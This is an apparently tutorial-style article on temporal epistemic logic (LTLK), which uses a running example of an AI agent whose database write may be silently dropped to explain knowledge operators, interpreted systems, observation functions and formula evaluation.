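# Temporal epistemic logic: specifying and checking what an AI system knows over time

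## Knowledge as information, and why it has to be combined with time

Temporal epistemic logic is a family of formal languages for stating what an agent knows and how its knowledge changes over time. It joins epistemic logic, which has an operator for "the agent knows that", with temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Computer scientists combined them in the 1980s to reason about networks of computers, where each machine has to act on the few messages that reach it. An agent is anything that receives information about a system and acts in it, such as a processor, a robot, a person or a language model that calls tools.

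An AI agent that has to save a record in a database sends a write request, and its log then shows "request sent". The database usually stores the record, but occasionally the connection drops the request without an error message. The log looks the same in both cases, so an agent that then reports success to its user asserts something it does not know. An engineer who wants to rule this out needs a precise definition of "know". She also needs a way to distinguish earlier from later times, because the agent could learn whether the record was saved by reading it back a moment later.

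### Knowing as ruling out

The usual meaning of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is usually taken as the start of modern epistemic logic. An agent's information leaves open a number of situations that might be the actual one, and the agent knows a statement if it is true in all of them (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, 2015). Philosophers call these situations possible worlds. The formula K_a φ means "agent a knows that φ", and it is true in a situation exactly when φ is true in every situation that a cannot tell apart from that one.

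After the agent sends its request, its log is consistent with two situations, one in which the database holds the record and one in which the request was lost. Let *stored* stand for "the database holds the record". Then K_a stored is false because *stored* is false in the second situation, and K_a ¬stored is false because ¬stored is false in the first. K_a(stored ∨ ¬stored) is trivially true, but it is much weaker than K_a stored ∨ K_a ¬stored, which means that the agent knows *whether* the database holds the record. To show that an agent does not know a statement, it is enough to find one situation that the agent cannot rule out and in which the statement is false.

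Knowledge can also be about knowledge. In both open situations, the database d knows whether it holds the record. The agent therefore knows that d knows whether the record is stored, written K_a(K_d stored ∨ K_d ¬stored). So the agent knows it can ask d, even though it doesn't know what the answer will be.

For knowledge in this sense, "cannot tell apart" means that the agent has the same information in both situations. Every situation is then indistinguishable from itself, the relation runs both ways, and it carries over from one pair to the next (if s looks like t and t looks like u, then s looks like u). Four laws follow:

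- **Truth**, K_a φ → φ: whatever an agent knows is true.
- **Closure under implication**, K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ) → K_a ψ: an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ.
- **Positive introspection**, K_a φ → K_a K_a φ: an agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- **Negative introspection**, ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ: an agent that does not know something knows that it does not.

The resulting system, called S5, also includes propositional logic and a rule that every agent knows whatever is true throughout the model. The truth law holds because the actual situation is always among those the agent cannot rule out. Closure holds because, if φ and φ → ψ are both true in all of those situations, so is ψ. Introspection holds because the agent could rule out exactly the same situations in any of them. If φ is true in all of them, K_a φ is true in all of them too, and if φ is false in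 any of them, K_a φ is false in all of them.

The laws are open to objection as descriptions of people. The truth law is the least contentious. It separates knowledge from belief, so an agent that wrongly concludes that its write succeeded believes this but does not know it. Under closure, an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, however hard to work out. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the objection to positive introspection with a pupil who cannot answer a question at first but gets there by asking further questions. Apparently he knew the answer without being aware of it. They call negative introspection the most debatable law. Someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is, but it is doubtful that, before anyone mentioned it, she knew that she did not know. These objections all concern awareness or effort, and they are much weaker if K describes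 the information available to a machine.

### The temporal operators

Temporal logic entered computing separately, through Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). By the standard definition at the time, a program was correct if it halted with the right output. That definition does not fit an operating system, which is supposed to keep running and has to be judged by its behaviour over time. Pnueli singled out two kinds of such behaviour. An invariance is a property that always holds, such as "two programs never use the printer at the same moment". An eventuality ties one event to a later one, such as "whenever a program requests a resource, the system eventually grants it". To express these, he adapted a logic of tenses from philosophy, keeping two operators for the future, F ("eventually") and G ("always"), and omitting the past because he did not need it. The second example is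 then written G(request → F grant).

Linear temporal logic, the version that matters most here, has grown from this beginning. Its formulas describe a *run*, which is one complete possible history of the system, infinite into the future, with positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. These are the operators, each applied to the lost write:

| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ at the next position | X sent: the request goes out at the next position |
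| F φ | φ now or later | F confirmed: a confirmation arrives now or later |
| G φ | φ now and always | G ¬confirmed: no confirmation arrives, now or ever |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ, and ψ does come | waiting U confirmed: the agent waits until a confirmation arrives |
| Y φ | φ at the previous position | Y sent: the request went out one position ago |
| P φ | φ now or earlier | P sent: the request has gone out, now or earlier |
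| H φ | φ now and always before | H connected: the connection has been up from the start |
| φ S ψ | φ ever since ψ | connected S sent: the connection has been up since the request went out |

Everyday speech would put the present outside the future, but F and G both include it, as they already did for Pnueli.

### What neither logic can state alone

Epistemic logic without time describes a single moment. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann e-mails Bob on Monday with the date of a dinner. Bob reads the message that evening, so he knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but Ann cannot yet tell that he has read it. He replies on Tuesday morning, and she reads the reply that evening. Now she knows that he knows that she knows, but he cannot tell whether his reply has reached her. Each stage needs its own set of open situations. A formula built from K operators can describe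 any one stage, but it cannot express "Ann will find out", because that sentence links one stage to another.

Linear temporal logic, by contrast, can describe how a run unfolds but not what an agent knows. Its formulas are evaluated on one run at a time, whereas knowledge depends on the other runs that would have looked the same to the agent. In one version of the database, an error line appears in the agent's log only after a failed write. In a second version, the same line sometimes appears after a successful write too. Both versions can produce an identical run in which the write fails and the error line appears, but the agent knows of the failure only with the first version. Any linear temporal formula has the same truth value on that run in both versions, so it cannot express this difference.

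A designer can sometimes do without K. If G(error → failed) holds on every run, the error line is a reliable sign of failure, and she can write "the error line is showing" instead of "the agent knows that the write failed". *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes how researchers have used local conditions like this to turn questions about knowledge into purely temporal ones. But someone has to find the right condition first, and the designer still has to compare runs to check a claim of ignorance, such as "the agent cannot tell that the write failed".

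Once a language has both kinds of operator, their order matters. Let *failed* mean that the write has failed, a fact that stays true once it has become true. Two sentences that sound nearly alike then come apart:

- F K_a failed: the agent will know that the write failed.
- K_a F failed: the agent knows that the write will fail.

Suppose that the connection drops the request and that the agent later reads the database back and finds nothing. The first formula is true at the start of this run because the agent will later discover the failure. The second is false because, at the start, the agent cannot rule out the runs in which the write succeeds. Now suppose instead that the database eventually discards every write of this kind, without notice and after a delay with no upper limit, and that the agent never gets to look. The write fails in every run, so the agent knows from the start that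 it will fail. But the agent never knows that the write *has* failed, because the request might still be in the queue. So neither formula implies the other. In practice, an engineer might want a third formula, K_a F(K_a stored ∨ K_a failed), which means that the agent knows it will find out whether the write was stored or failed.

Published specifications have the same form. Lomuscio and Penczek use a puzzle by David Chaum in which three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner. The cryptographers want to find out whether the agency paid, without exposing a colleague who did. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see, and each cryptographer announces whether the two coins she sees are the same or different. A payer announces the opposite of what she sees. Around a circle of coins, the number of changes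 between heads and tails is always even, so if everyone announces truthfully, the number of "different" announcements is even. An odd number means that one of the three paid. A cryptographer who did not pay still cannot tell which of the others did, because she cannot see the coin they share, and either of them could have paid, depending on how that coin fell. The requirement therefore combines the next-step operator with both knowledge and ignorance: if the number is odd and she did not pay, then at the next step she knows that one of the others paid, but not which one.

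Knowledge can also lapse. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the example of a processor that knows at three o'clock that its clock shows three. At four o'clock it no longer knows this, because the clock no longer shows three. Whether it knows that it once knew depends on what it remembers. If it keeps its full history, it does, and the past operator P can express this as K_a P K_a three.

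The language with all these operators is linear temporal logic with a knowledge operator for each agent, or LTLK. It is also called KLTL or epistemic LTL.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

When Halpern and Moses first presented their work, in 1984, designers of network protocols already talked about knowledge informally. They would typically argue that a sender which has received an acknowledgement knows that its packet has arrived, and so can safely discard its copy. But the word did not appear in formal proofs. Halpern and Moses defined it by adapting Hintikka's scheme so that the worlds are *points*, each consisting of a run and a position in it. At every point a processor has a view, which is some function of what it has observed so far, and it knows a fact if the fact holds at all points where it has the same view. Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam, and separately Stanley Rosenschein,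 arrived at similar models around the same time. Using points as worlds makes it straightforward to combine knowledge with time, because temporal operators range over points in the same run, while K ranges over the points, in any run, that the processor cannot tell from the present one.

This definition does not refer to sentences stored in the machine. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, contrast it with the classical approach in AI, which attributes knowledge to a machine based on what its data structures encode. They call their own notion external because the designer uses it to reason about the system, while a process cannot answer questions on the basis of knowledge in this sense. The process need not be aware of the knowledge or compute anything to obtain it. Halpern and Moses give the extreme example of a processor that has the same view at every point. It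 registers nothing, but it still knows every fact that holds at all points of the system.

The engineer can therefore work out what the database agent knows from the set of runs the system can produce and what the agent sees in each. She doesn't have to inspect the model that drives the agent or find an inner representation of "the write failed". But her verdict is only as good as her list of runs. If she forgets that the connection can drop requests, every request in her runs leads to a stored record, so K_a F stored comes out true as soon as the agent sends one. That result comes from her omission, since the agent has no more information than before.

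The runs also determine which states of knowledge can arise. The S5 laws hold in every system of this kind, but Fagin and colleagues show that some systems satisfy further laws. In their example, Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows two things about Bob: if p is true, he knows this, and if p is false, he does not. S5 allows this. Now suppose that p is a fact about the weather, that Alice and Bob are honest and never forget, and that they learn only by first observing and then talking. If p were false, Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know p", and she would conclude that p is false. But two people who have no information about the weather between them cannot discover it by talking. So p must be true, and since this reasoning applies wherever Alice has the same information, she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not know whether p is true.

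Let p instead be "the line between us is working", and suppose Alice sends Bob a greeting that arrives. Bob now knows p. Alice does not, because she cannot tell whether the greeting got through. If the line were dead, Bob could not tell whether it had failed or Alice had not written. This is the state of knowledge that the earlier argument ruled out. That argument fails here because Bob's reply has to travel over the line in question. An agent that sends a write over an unreliable connection is in Alice's position.

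Halpern and Vardi published a study of the complexity of reasoning about knowledge and time in the same year, 1986. In 1995, they and their co-authors Fagin and Moses drew these papers together in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*. In *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics*, van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan (2011) describe the textbook as the culmination of that early work. Its central notion is the interpreted system, which is a set of runs together with an account of which basic facts are true at each point.

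## Modelling an AI system by its runs and observations

An interpreted system can contain infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, so a modeller describes a finite machine that generates them. She lists the facts that matter, defines the states of the whole system and the transitions between them, and specifies what each agent sees in each state. A mistake in any of these steps can change what the agents count as knowing.

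### The lost write in nine states

The database agent of the previous section has real counterparts. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language model that operates a coating machine through software tools. Every tool that changes the machine returns as soon as the control software accepts the request, so a successful return doesn't show whether the change took effect. The software accepted one form of command but discarded it without logging it, so the caller believed that a power supply was on while it stayed off. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a service). Those failures occurred when reading data, for example when a service ignored a search filter. They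 list ignored writes as another kind, which an agent could catch by reading the record back, but they did not test this kind.

In the example, agent a sends a write request and the tool always answers "accepted". By then, either the database has stored the record or the connection has dropped the request, and nobody sees which. Agent a then checks by trying to read the record back. The check returns "found", returns "missing" or times out, and nothing more happens after that. A supervising agent, b, sees the acceptance and whether the check finished, but not its result.

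Eight facts are enough for this story:

- *sent*: the request goes out at this position
- *stored*: the database holds the record
- *lost*: the connection has dropped the request
- *accepted*: the tool answers "accepted"
- *found* and *missing*: the check returns this answer
- *ran*: the check returns an answer of either kind
- *timeout*: the check returns no answer

The designer cares mainly about *stored* and *lost*. The others are on the list because an agent sees them, and *ran* is there only because b sees it. Details such as the record's contents or the check's duration in milliseconds belong in the model only if a requirement or an observation depends on them.

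These facts combine into nine states. S stands for a stored record and L for a lost one.

| State | Position | Facts that hold | a sees | b sees | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | sent | sent | sent | S1 or L1 |
| S1 | 1 | stored, accepted | accepted | accepted | S-found or S-timeout |
| L1 | 1 | lost, accepted | accepted | accepted | L-missing or L-timeout |
| S-found | 2 | stored, found, ran | found, ran | ran | S-end |
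| L-missing | 2 | lost, missing, ran | missing, ran | ran | L-end |
| S-timeout | 2 | stored, timeout | timeout | timeout | S-end |
| L-timeout | 2 | lost, timeout | timeout | timeout | L-end |
| S-end | 3 onwards | stored | nothing | nothing | S-end |
| L-end | 3 onwards | lost | nothing | nothing | L-end |

The columns for a and b show their *observation functions*. An observation function maps each state to the part of it that one agent sees. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines it by choosing a set of visible facts for each agent. The agent's observation in a state is the set of its visible facts that hold in that state. Agent a's visible facts are all except *stored* and *lost*, and agent b's are *sent*, *accepted*, *ran* and *timeout*.

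An agent's observation is a function of the state, so two situations in which the agent sees different things must be different states. A check on a stored record can succeed or time out, and the model includes this outcome in the state. Position 2 therefore has four states, although the record can be in only two conditions.

Following the arrows from the start gives four runs:

- r1: start, S1, S-found, S-end, S-end, …
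- r2: start, L1, L-missing, L-end, L-end, …
- r3: start, S1, S-timeout, S-end, S-end, …
- r4: start, L1, L-timeout, L-end, L-end, …

The end states loop because runs must be infinite. Agent a observes the same things throughout r3 as throughout r4. Agent b cannot distinguish r3 from r4 either, or r1 from r2.

The transitions sometimes generate runs that the engineer has reason to exclude. If agent a repeated the check until it got an answer, the graph would also contain a run in which the check times out forever. The engineer may be able to exclude that run because the network always recovers eventually. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* handles this with a set of admissible runs, which the modeller specifies separately from the transitions. Excluding a run can change what an agent knows. An agent that can rule out endless time-outs knows from the start that it will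 eventually get an answer. Halpern and Moses also express assumptions about a network through the set of runs. They call a system truly asynchronous if its set of runs allows any message to arrive after an arbitrarily long delay.

### Interpreted systems and Kripke structures

The table does not show who does what. An interpreted system makes this explicit by dividing each state of the whole system, the *global state*, into a local state for each agent and a state of the environment, which holds everything else. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, build one from the following parts:

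- a set of local states Lᵢ for each agent i, and a set Lₑ for the environment
- a set of actions for each agent and for the environment, including the action of doing nothing
- a *protocol* for each of them, which maps a local state to the actions allowed in it
- a transition function, which takes a global state and one action from everybody and returns the next global state
- an initial global state, and a list of the basic facts that hold in each global state

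Agent i cannot tell two global states apart exactly when its local state is the same in both.

For the lost write, the environment's state is "pending", "stored" or "lost". At the start, agent a sends the request, agent b does nothing, and the environment's protocol allows it to store the write or drop it. At position 1, agent a runs the check, and the environment may answer it or let it time out. From then on everyone is idle. If the local states are just the observations in the table, a has six and b has five, so there are 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 conceivable global states, of which only nine are reachable from the start.

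Because a protocol is a function of the local state, an agent has the same options wherever its local state is the same. No protocol can make agent a run the check only when the write was lost, since a is in the same local state in S1 and L1.

The modeller decides how much information a local state contains. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* assumes that it contains all the information the agent has access to, while *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) lets the details depend on the application. A local state could be the latest message or the full log of messages. The section "Deciding what the agent remembers" discusses this choice.

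Algorithms usually start from a simpler object, a *Kripke structure* with observations. This is a graph like the one in the table, with states, one or more initial states, arrows between states, the facts that hold in each state, and an observation function Oᵢ for each agent i. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) uses such structures. In them, agent i cannot tell state s from state s′ exactly when Oᵢ(s) = Oᵢ(s′).

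An interpreted system is easy to translate into a Kripke structure and back. The states of the Kripke structure are the reachable global states, an arrow leads from one state to another wherever some allowed combination of actions does, and Oᵢ returns agent i's local state. In the other direction, the whole state s becomes the environment's state and Oᵢ(s) becomes agent i's local state. Both translations preserve the runs and which states each agent cannot tell apart, so formulas about time and knowledge keep their truth values. However, the Kripke structure omits the actions and protocols, which an engineer needs in order to change an agent's behaviour.

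### The context as a local state

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the standard language-model agent as a model that runs repeatedly over a growing text log of past actions and observations. This log, the agent's context, is its local state. It contains the instructions, the user's messages, the agent's earlier outputs and the tool results so far. The agent cannot tell two points apart if its context is the same in both. If the software cuts old text to save space, the agent has limited memory. User messages and tool results are the observations, as in *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with many tools. The network's weights do not change during a run, so they belong to the protocol, which determines what the agent may do next given its context.

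*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) makes the same distinction between agent and environment. It represents a tool call by the agent's action, the tool's response, and the state of the world before and after. A call is *atomic* if the response faithfully encodes the change in the world, so after an atomic write the agent would know at once whether the database had stored the record. The write in the running example is not atomic, because the agent can receive "accepted" whether or not the database stored the record. The paper adds a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown, much like "found", "missing" and a time-out in the running example.

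Researchers more often describe such agents with a partially observable Markov decision process. *NeSyFS* (2026), for example, uses hidden environment states, a probability for each transition and a probability for each observation. To get a model for LTLK, a modeller can keep the states and replace "with probability 0.01" by "possibly". If the same hidden state can produce different observations, she splits it, as with the time-outs. The resulting model leaves out how likely anything is, so after observing "accepted", an agent does not know that its write succeeded, whether writes fail once in a million times or half the time.

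The protocol is harder to specify than the context. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, notes that the random element in language models breaks the assumptions of classical verification. When software samples a model's output, almost any text has some chance of appearing, so a protocol that covered every possible output would allow almost everything. But an engineer can control the surrounding program that carries out the tool calls. If that program accepts only "write", "check" and "report", she can allow the agent any of the three in every context. The running example is stricter because its program runs exactly one check after every write, whatever the language model produces.

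### Neural agents with recurrent memory

Other agents carry their memory as numbers. A recurrent neural network takes in one observation at a time and updates a list of real numbers, its *hidden state*, which influences its later actions. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, model a group of such agents in a shared environment. For one agent, the equations come to this:

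- x(t) ∈ τ(x(t−1), a(t−1)): the new environment state is one of those that the old state and the agent's action allow.
- o(t) = obs(x(t)): the observation is a function of the environment state.
- (a(t), h(t+1)) = r(o(t), h(t)): the network turns the observation and its hidden state h into an action and a new hidden state.

This has the same structure as an interpreted system, with x as the environment's state and o and h together as the local state. But the components are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states. Hosseini and colleagues show that checking arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic on these systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives a correct answer in every case. The problem is decidable for formulas that cover only a fixed number of future steps.

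The method first computes upper and lower bounds on everything the system could do at each step. These bounds are quick to compute but may include behaviour that cannot occur. If they don't settle the question, the method uses an exact solver. For properties that must hold for ever, it looks for a set of states that contains all the initial ones, satisfies the property, and has no transition leading out of it.

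One test was Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole within each of four angle limits for ever, and each proof took under 12 seconds. They showed within 3 seconds that a network with a single layer of 16 units fails every limit. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four queries timed out at 10,000 seconds. In a simulated moon landing, they checked the craft's tilt ten steps ahead in 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the best earlier method. With two or four agents moving towards landmarks, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They replaced the environments' trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs apply to the approximated physics.

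None of these specifications contains a knowledge operator. Their basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the angle is at most ε". Hosseini and colleagues remark that adding the hidden states to the language would be trivial, but this would not give them K, because K_a φ compares runs and a formula about h describes only the contents of the memory on one run. The Cart Pole controller sees the position of the cart and the angle of the pole at each step. Two successive readings might reveal which way the pole is moving, so it is reasonable to ask whether the controller always knows this. The model has everything needed to define the answer, including the observation function, but their language cannot express the question.

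### Missing runs and impossible runs

As the previous section showed, an engineer who forgets that the connection can drop requests credits the agent with knowledge it lacks. Omitting a single run can cause the same error. Suppose she believes that the check times out only when the database is busy saving the record, and so omits r4. In the remaining runs, a time-out occurs only after a successful write. As soon as the check times out, agent a therefore knows, in this model, that the database holds the record. In the real system, a time-out doesn't show that the record was saved, yet the agent would report success after one.

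The nine-state model is open to this objection too, because it contains no run in which the record is stored and the check returns "missing". Mansoor and colleagues point out that many databases copy new data to their servers with a delay, so a read straight after a write can miss a record that is there. A badly worded query can have the same effect. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent a business database the same search with two spellings of a job title. The database returned 28,417 results for "vp" and none for "vice_president", and both responses carried the code for success. A model of such a database needs a tenth state, in which the record is stored and *a* sees "missing", and a fifth run that passes through it. With that run added, "found" still proves that the record is stored, but "missing" no longer proves that it is lost.

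A model can also include runs that cannot happen. Modellers often allow this on purpose, because a coarse model is smaller and easier to build than an exact one. Such an *over-approximation* is safe for ordinary temporal requirements, because a formula that holds on every run of the larger set also holds on every real run. The worst outcome is a false alarm. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) extends this result to knowledge in a logic called ACTLK, whose formulas can attribute knowledge to an agent but cannot deny it. Extra runs can only reduce what an agent knows, so anything it knows in the coarse model it also knows in the real system.

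Requirements of ignorance are different, because a model can satisfy them only by including a run that never occurs. Suppose that b must never learn that a write was lost (G ¬K_b lost). The four-run model satisfies this requirement because b sees the same in r1 as in r2 and the same in r3 as in r4, and the record is stored in one run of each pair. But suppose that, in the real system, a read can time out only when the record is missing. Then r3 is impossible, so whenever b sees a time-out, the actual run is r4 and b knows that the write was lost. The model satisfied the requirement only because it included r3. With r3 included, the engineer also can't see from the model that, after a time-out, agent a could safely conclude that it should send the write again.

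Control engineers have run into this problem when studying *opacity*, the requirement that an observer never becomes sure of a secret. *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares it with diagnosability, the requirement that an observer can detect a fault. The standard relation between a system and its simplified model can preserve diagnosability but does not preserve opacity, so the paper defines a stricter relation that does. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) discusses the problem as the "refinement paradox". For example, a specification may allow a program to set a public variable v to 0 or 1, whatever the secret number h is. The program v := h mod 2 satisfies this specification but leaves out the runs that kept h secret, those in which v differs from h mod 2. Anyone who knows the program can therefore tell from v whether h is odd.

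Leaving runs out doesn't solve the problem, because the secret might leak in one of the omitted runs. A secrecy verdict therefore needs a model with neither extra nor missing runs, as far as the agents' observations are concerned. One way to simplify a model while preserving this property is to require a *bisimulation* between the original and the simplified model, meaning that each can match the other's behaviour. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (2010) proves that a version of bisimulation that also accounts for what the agents can distinguish preserves the truth of knowledge formulas. An engineer without such a proof can still test whether the runs that provide the cover occur in the real system. Here she would store a record and try to make the check time out. If she never succeeds, she has reason to doubt the verdict.

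### Events that update a model

Dynamic epistemic logic starts from a model of a single moment, and each event turns that model into a new one, so the runs don't have to be fixed in advance. In a typical example from *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Anne may or may not read a letter, and the event changes what she and Bob can rule out.

An event model lists the events that might be taking place, the condition under which each is possible, and which of them each agent can tell apart. The check in the running example has three events: "found", possible only if the record is stored; "missing", possible only if it is lost; and "timeout", always possible. Agent a can tell all three apart, while b cannot tell "found" from "missing". Just before the check there are two situations, stored and lost, which neither agent can distinguish. The update pairs each situation with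 each event possible in it, giving four pairs: stored with "found", lost with "missing", and each situation with "timeout". An agent cannot distinguish two pairs if it could distinguish neither their situations nor their events. The four pairs are the four states at position 2, and each agent can tell apart the same ones as before.

In their 2011 comparison of the two approaches, van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe that a dynamic formula specifies the change directly in its operator, whereas the meaning of a step in time can be found only in the underlying model. The dynamic approach is convenient for a short sequence of announcements but has drawbacks for an agent that keeps running. The dynamic language they use has no "always" or "eventually". Its events change what agents know but leave the basic facts unchanged, so it can describe the check but not the write. The update rule also builds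 in memory, since an agent that could tell two situations apart before an event can still do so afterwards.

Given a starting model and a dynamic formula, one can construct an interpreted system in which a temporal version of the formula has the same truth value. This requires writing out the sequences of events that the dynamic formula leaves implicit, which become the system's runs.

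## Evaluating a formula at a point of a run

The nine-state model of the lost write specifies four runs and what each agent sees along them. The truth of an LTLK formula at a point depends only on these, so a reader can answer any question about the agents' knowledge in this model by hand.

### The language

A formula of LTLK has one of eight forms:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ | Y φ | φ S φ | K_a φ

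Here p stands for any basic fact, such as *lost*, and a for any agent. Each φ on the right can be any formula, so the operators nest freely. K_b Y K_a lost, for example, means that b knows that, one position ago, a knew that the write was lost. The remaining operators are abbreviations:

- φ ∨ ψ and φ → ψ come from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way, and ⊤ is a formula that is always true, such as p ∨ ¬p.
- F φ is ⊤ U φ, and G φ is ¬F ¬φ.
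- P φ is ⊤ S φ, and H φ is ¬P ¬φ.
- W_a φ is K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ, "a knows whether φ".

We write r(n) for the state at position n of run r, and M, r, n ⊨ φ for "φ is true at position n of r in the model M". The following clauses agree with those Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) give in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*. Finkbeiner and Siber use the logic to ask, for instance, whether a rejected job applicant can know which other application would have succeeded.

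| Formula | True at position n of r if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| p | p holds in r(n) | p is the case now |
| ¬φ | not M, r, n ⊨ φ | φ is not true now |
| φ ∧ ψ | M, r, n ⊨ φ and M, r, n ⊨ ψ | φ and ψ are both true now |
| X φ | M, r, n+1 ⊨ φ | φ is true at the next position |
| φ U ψ | for some k ≥ n, M, r, k ⊨ ψ, and M, r, j ⊨ φ whenever n ≤ j < k | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position before that, starting now |
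| Y φ | n > 0 and M, r, n−1 ⊨ φ | there was a previous position, and φ was true there |
| φ S ψ | for some k ≤ n, M, r, k ⊨ ψ, and M, r, j ⊨ φ whenever k < j ≤ n | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every position since |
| K_a φ | M, r′, n′ ⊨ φ for every point (r′, n′) with (r, n) ∼_a (r′, n′) | φ is true at every point that a cannot tell from this one |

Only the last clause depends on runs other than r. If ψ is true now, then φ U ψ and φ S ψ are true whatever the value of φ.

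Y φ is false at position 0 for every φ, because no position comes before it. The formula ¬Y ⊤ is therefore true only at position 0, Y ¬Y ⊤ is true only at position 1, and so on, so every position has a formula that is true only there. *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators* (2018) does the same with a weaker "previous" operator, which is true at position 0 whatever formula it is applied to.

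Papers differ on such details, so a formula copied from one to another can change meaning. Bollig numbers positions from 1 and starts from a strict until, U⁺, which places no condition on the present position. The formula φ U⁺ ψ requires ψ at some later position and φ at every position strictly in between. The ordinary φ U ψ is then defined as ψ ∨ (φ ∧ (φ U⁺ ψ)). "Next" can also be defined from U⁺, with X φ as ⊥ U⁺ φ, where ⊥ is a formula that is never true. Since ⊥ would have to be true at any position strictly in between, there can be none, and φ must hold at the next position.

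### Which points an agent cannot tell apart

The clause for K_a depends on the relation ∼_a, which the modeller has to choose. The default here is *synchronous perfect recall*, and Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, define it by two conditions. Agent a cannot tell (r, n) from (r′, n′) if

- n = n′, and
- O_a(r(k)) = O_a(r′(k)) for every k from 0 to n.

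The two points are related when they have the same position and a has made the same observations in the same order on the way to them. The first condition makes the relation synchronous, so the observer knows that a transition has occurred even if the observation has not changed (*Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic*, 2014). The second expresses perfect recall, because once a's observations differ at one position, a can tell the two runs apart at every later position. Other memory assumptions change the relation but keep the same clause for K_a.

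With this relation, K_a φ is true at position n of r exactly when φ is true at position n of every run on which a has made the same n+1 observations. The observations may differ after n, and if φ contains F or G, its truth at n can depend on what happens later in each run.

In the running example, nobody sees any difference between the four runs at positions 0 and 1. The check at position 2 separates some of them:

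| Positions | Runs that a cannot tell apart | Runs that b cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | {r1, r2, r3, r4} | {r1, r2, r3, r4} |
| 2 onwards | {r1}, {r2}, {r3, r4} | {r1, r2}, {r3, r4} |

From position 3 on, both agents see nothing on any run. The groups stay as they were at position 2 because the relation compares whole sequences, which still differ in their third entry.

### Whole systems and single logs

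A model M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ, if φ is true at position 0 of every run. The nine-state model therefore satisfies ¬lost, because the connection has not dropped anything at position 0. The claim that no write is ever lost is G ¬lost, which the model does not satisfy. Some papers, such as *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators*, avoid this confusion by requiring φ to be true at every position of every run, so a reader has to check which convention a paper follows.

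A model can also satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. F K_a lost is true at the start of r2 and false at the start of r1, so M satisfies neither it nor its negation. For any agent a, M ⊨ φ exactly when M ⊨ K_a φ. If φ is true at the start of every run, it is true at the start of those that a cannot rule out, and the converse follows from the truth law. This equivalence explains why agents have knowledge in an incomplete model that they lack in reality.

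An agent in operation does not know which run it is on. It has only its log, a sequence of observations u = o₀ o₁ … oₙ. For this case, Bollig defines satisfaction relative to a sequence: M, u ⊨_a φ means that φ is true at position n of every run on which a's first n+1 observations are u. Take any run r on which a has observed u by position n. Then

M, u ⊨_a φ exactly when M, r, n ⊨ K_a φ.

Both sides quantify over the same runs, because the left side covers the runs that produce u and the right side covers those on which a has observed what it observed on r, which is u. So whether a knows φ depends only on a's log and the model, and anyone who has both can work it out without knowing which run is the actual one.

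Suppose a's log is "sent", "accepted", "missing". Only r2 produces this sequence, so M, u ⊨_a lost. If the last entry is instead a time-out, both r3 and r4 fit, so neither lost nor ¬lost is satisfied relative to u, although their disjunction is. The sequence u must be one that some run of the model can produce. If the log contained "found" followed by "missing", no run would fit, which would show that the model is wrong. Every formula, including lost ∧ ¬lost, would then be true of all the fitting runs, because there would be none.

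### The lost write by hand

The engineer would like agent a to discover every lost write sooner or later:

G(lost → F K_a lost)

To evaluate this, start from the innermost part and work outwards, noting at each stage the positions where the subformula is true.

| Formula | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost | never | from 1 | never | from 1 |
| K_a lost | never | from 2 | never | never |
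| F K_a lost | never | always | never | never |
| lost → F K_a lost | always | always | always | only at 0 |
| G(lost → F K_a lost) | always | always | always | never |

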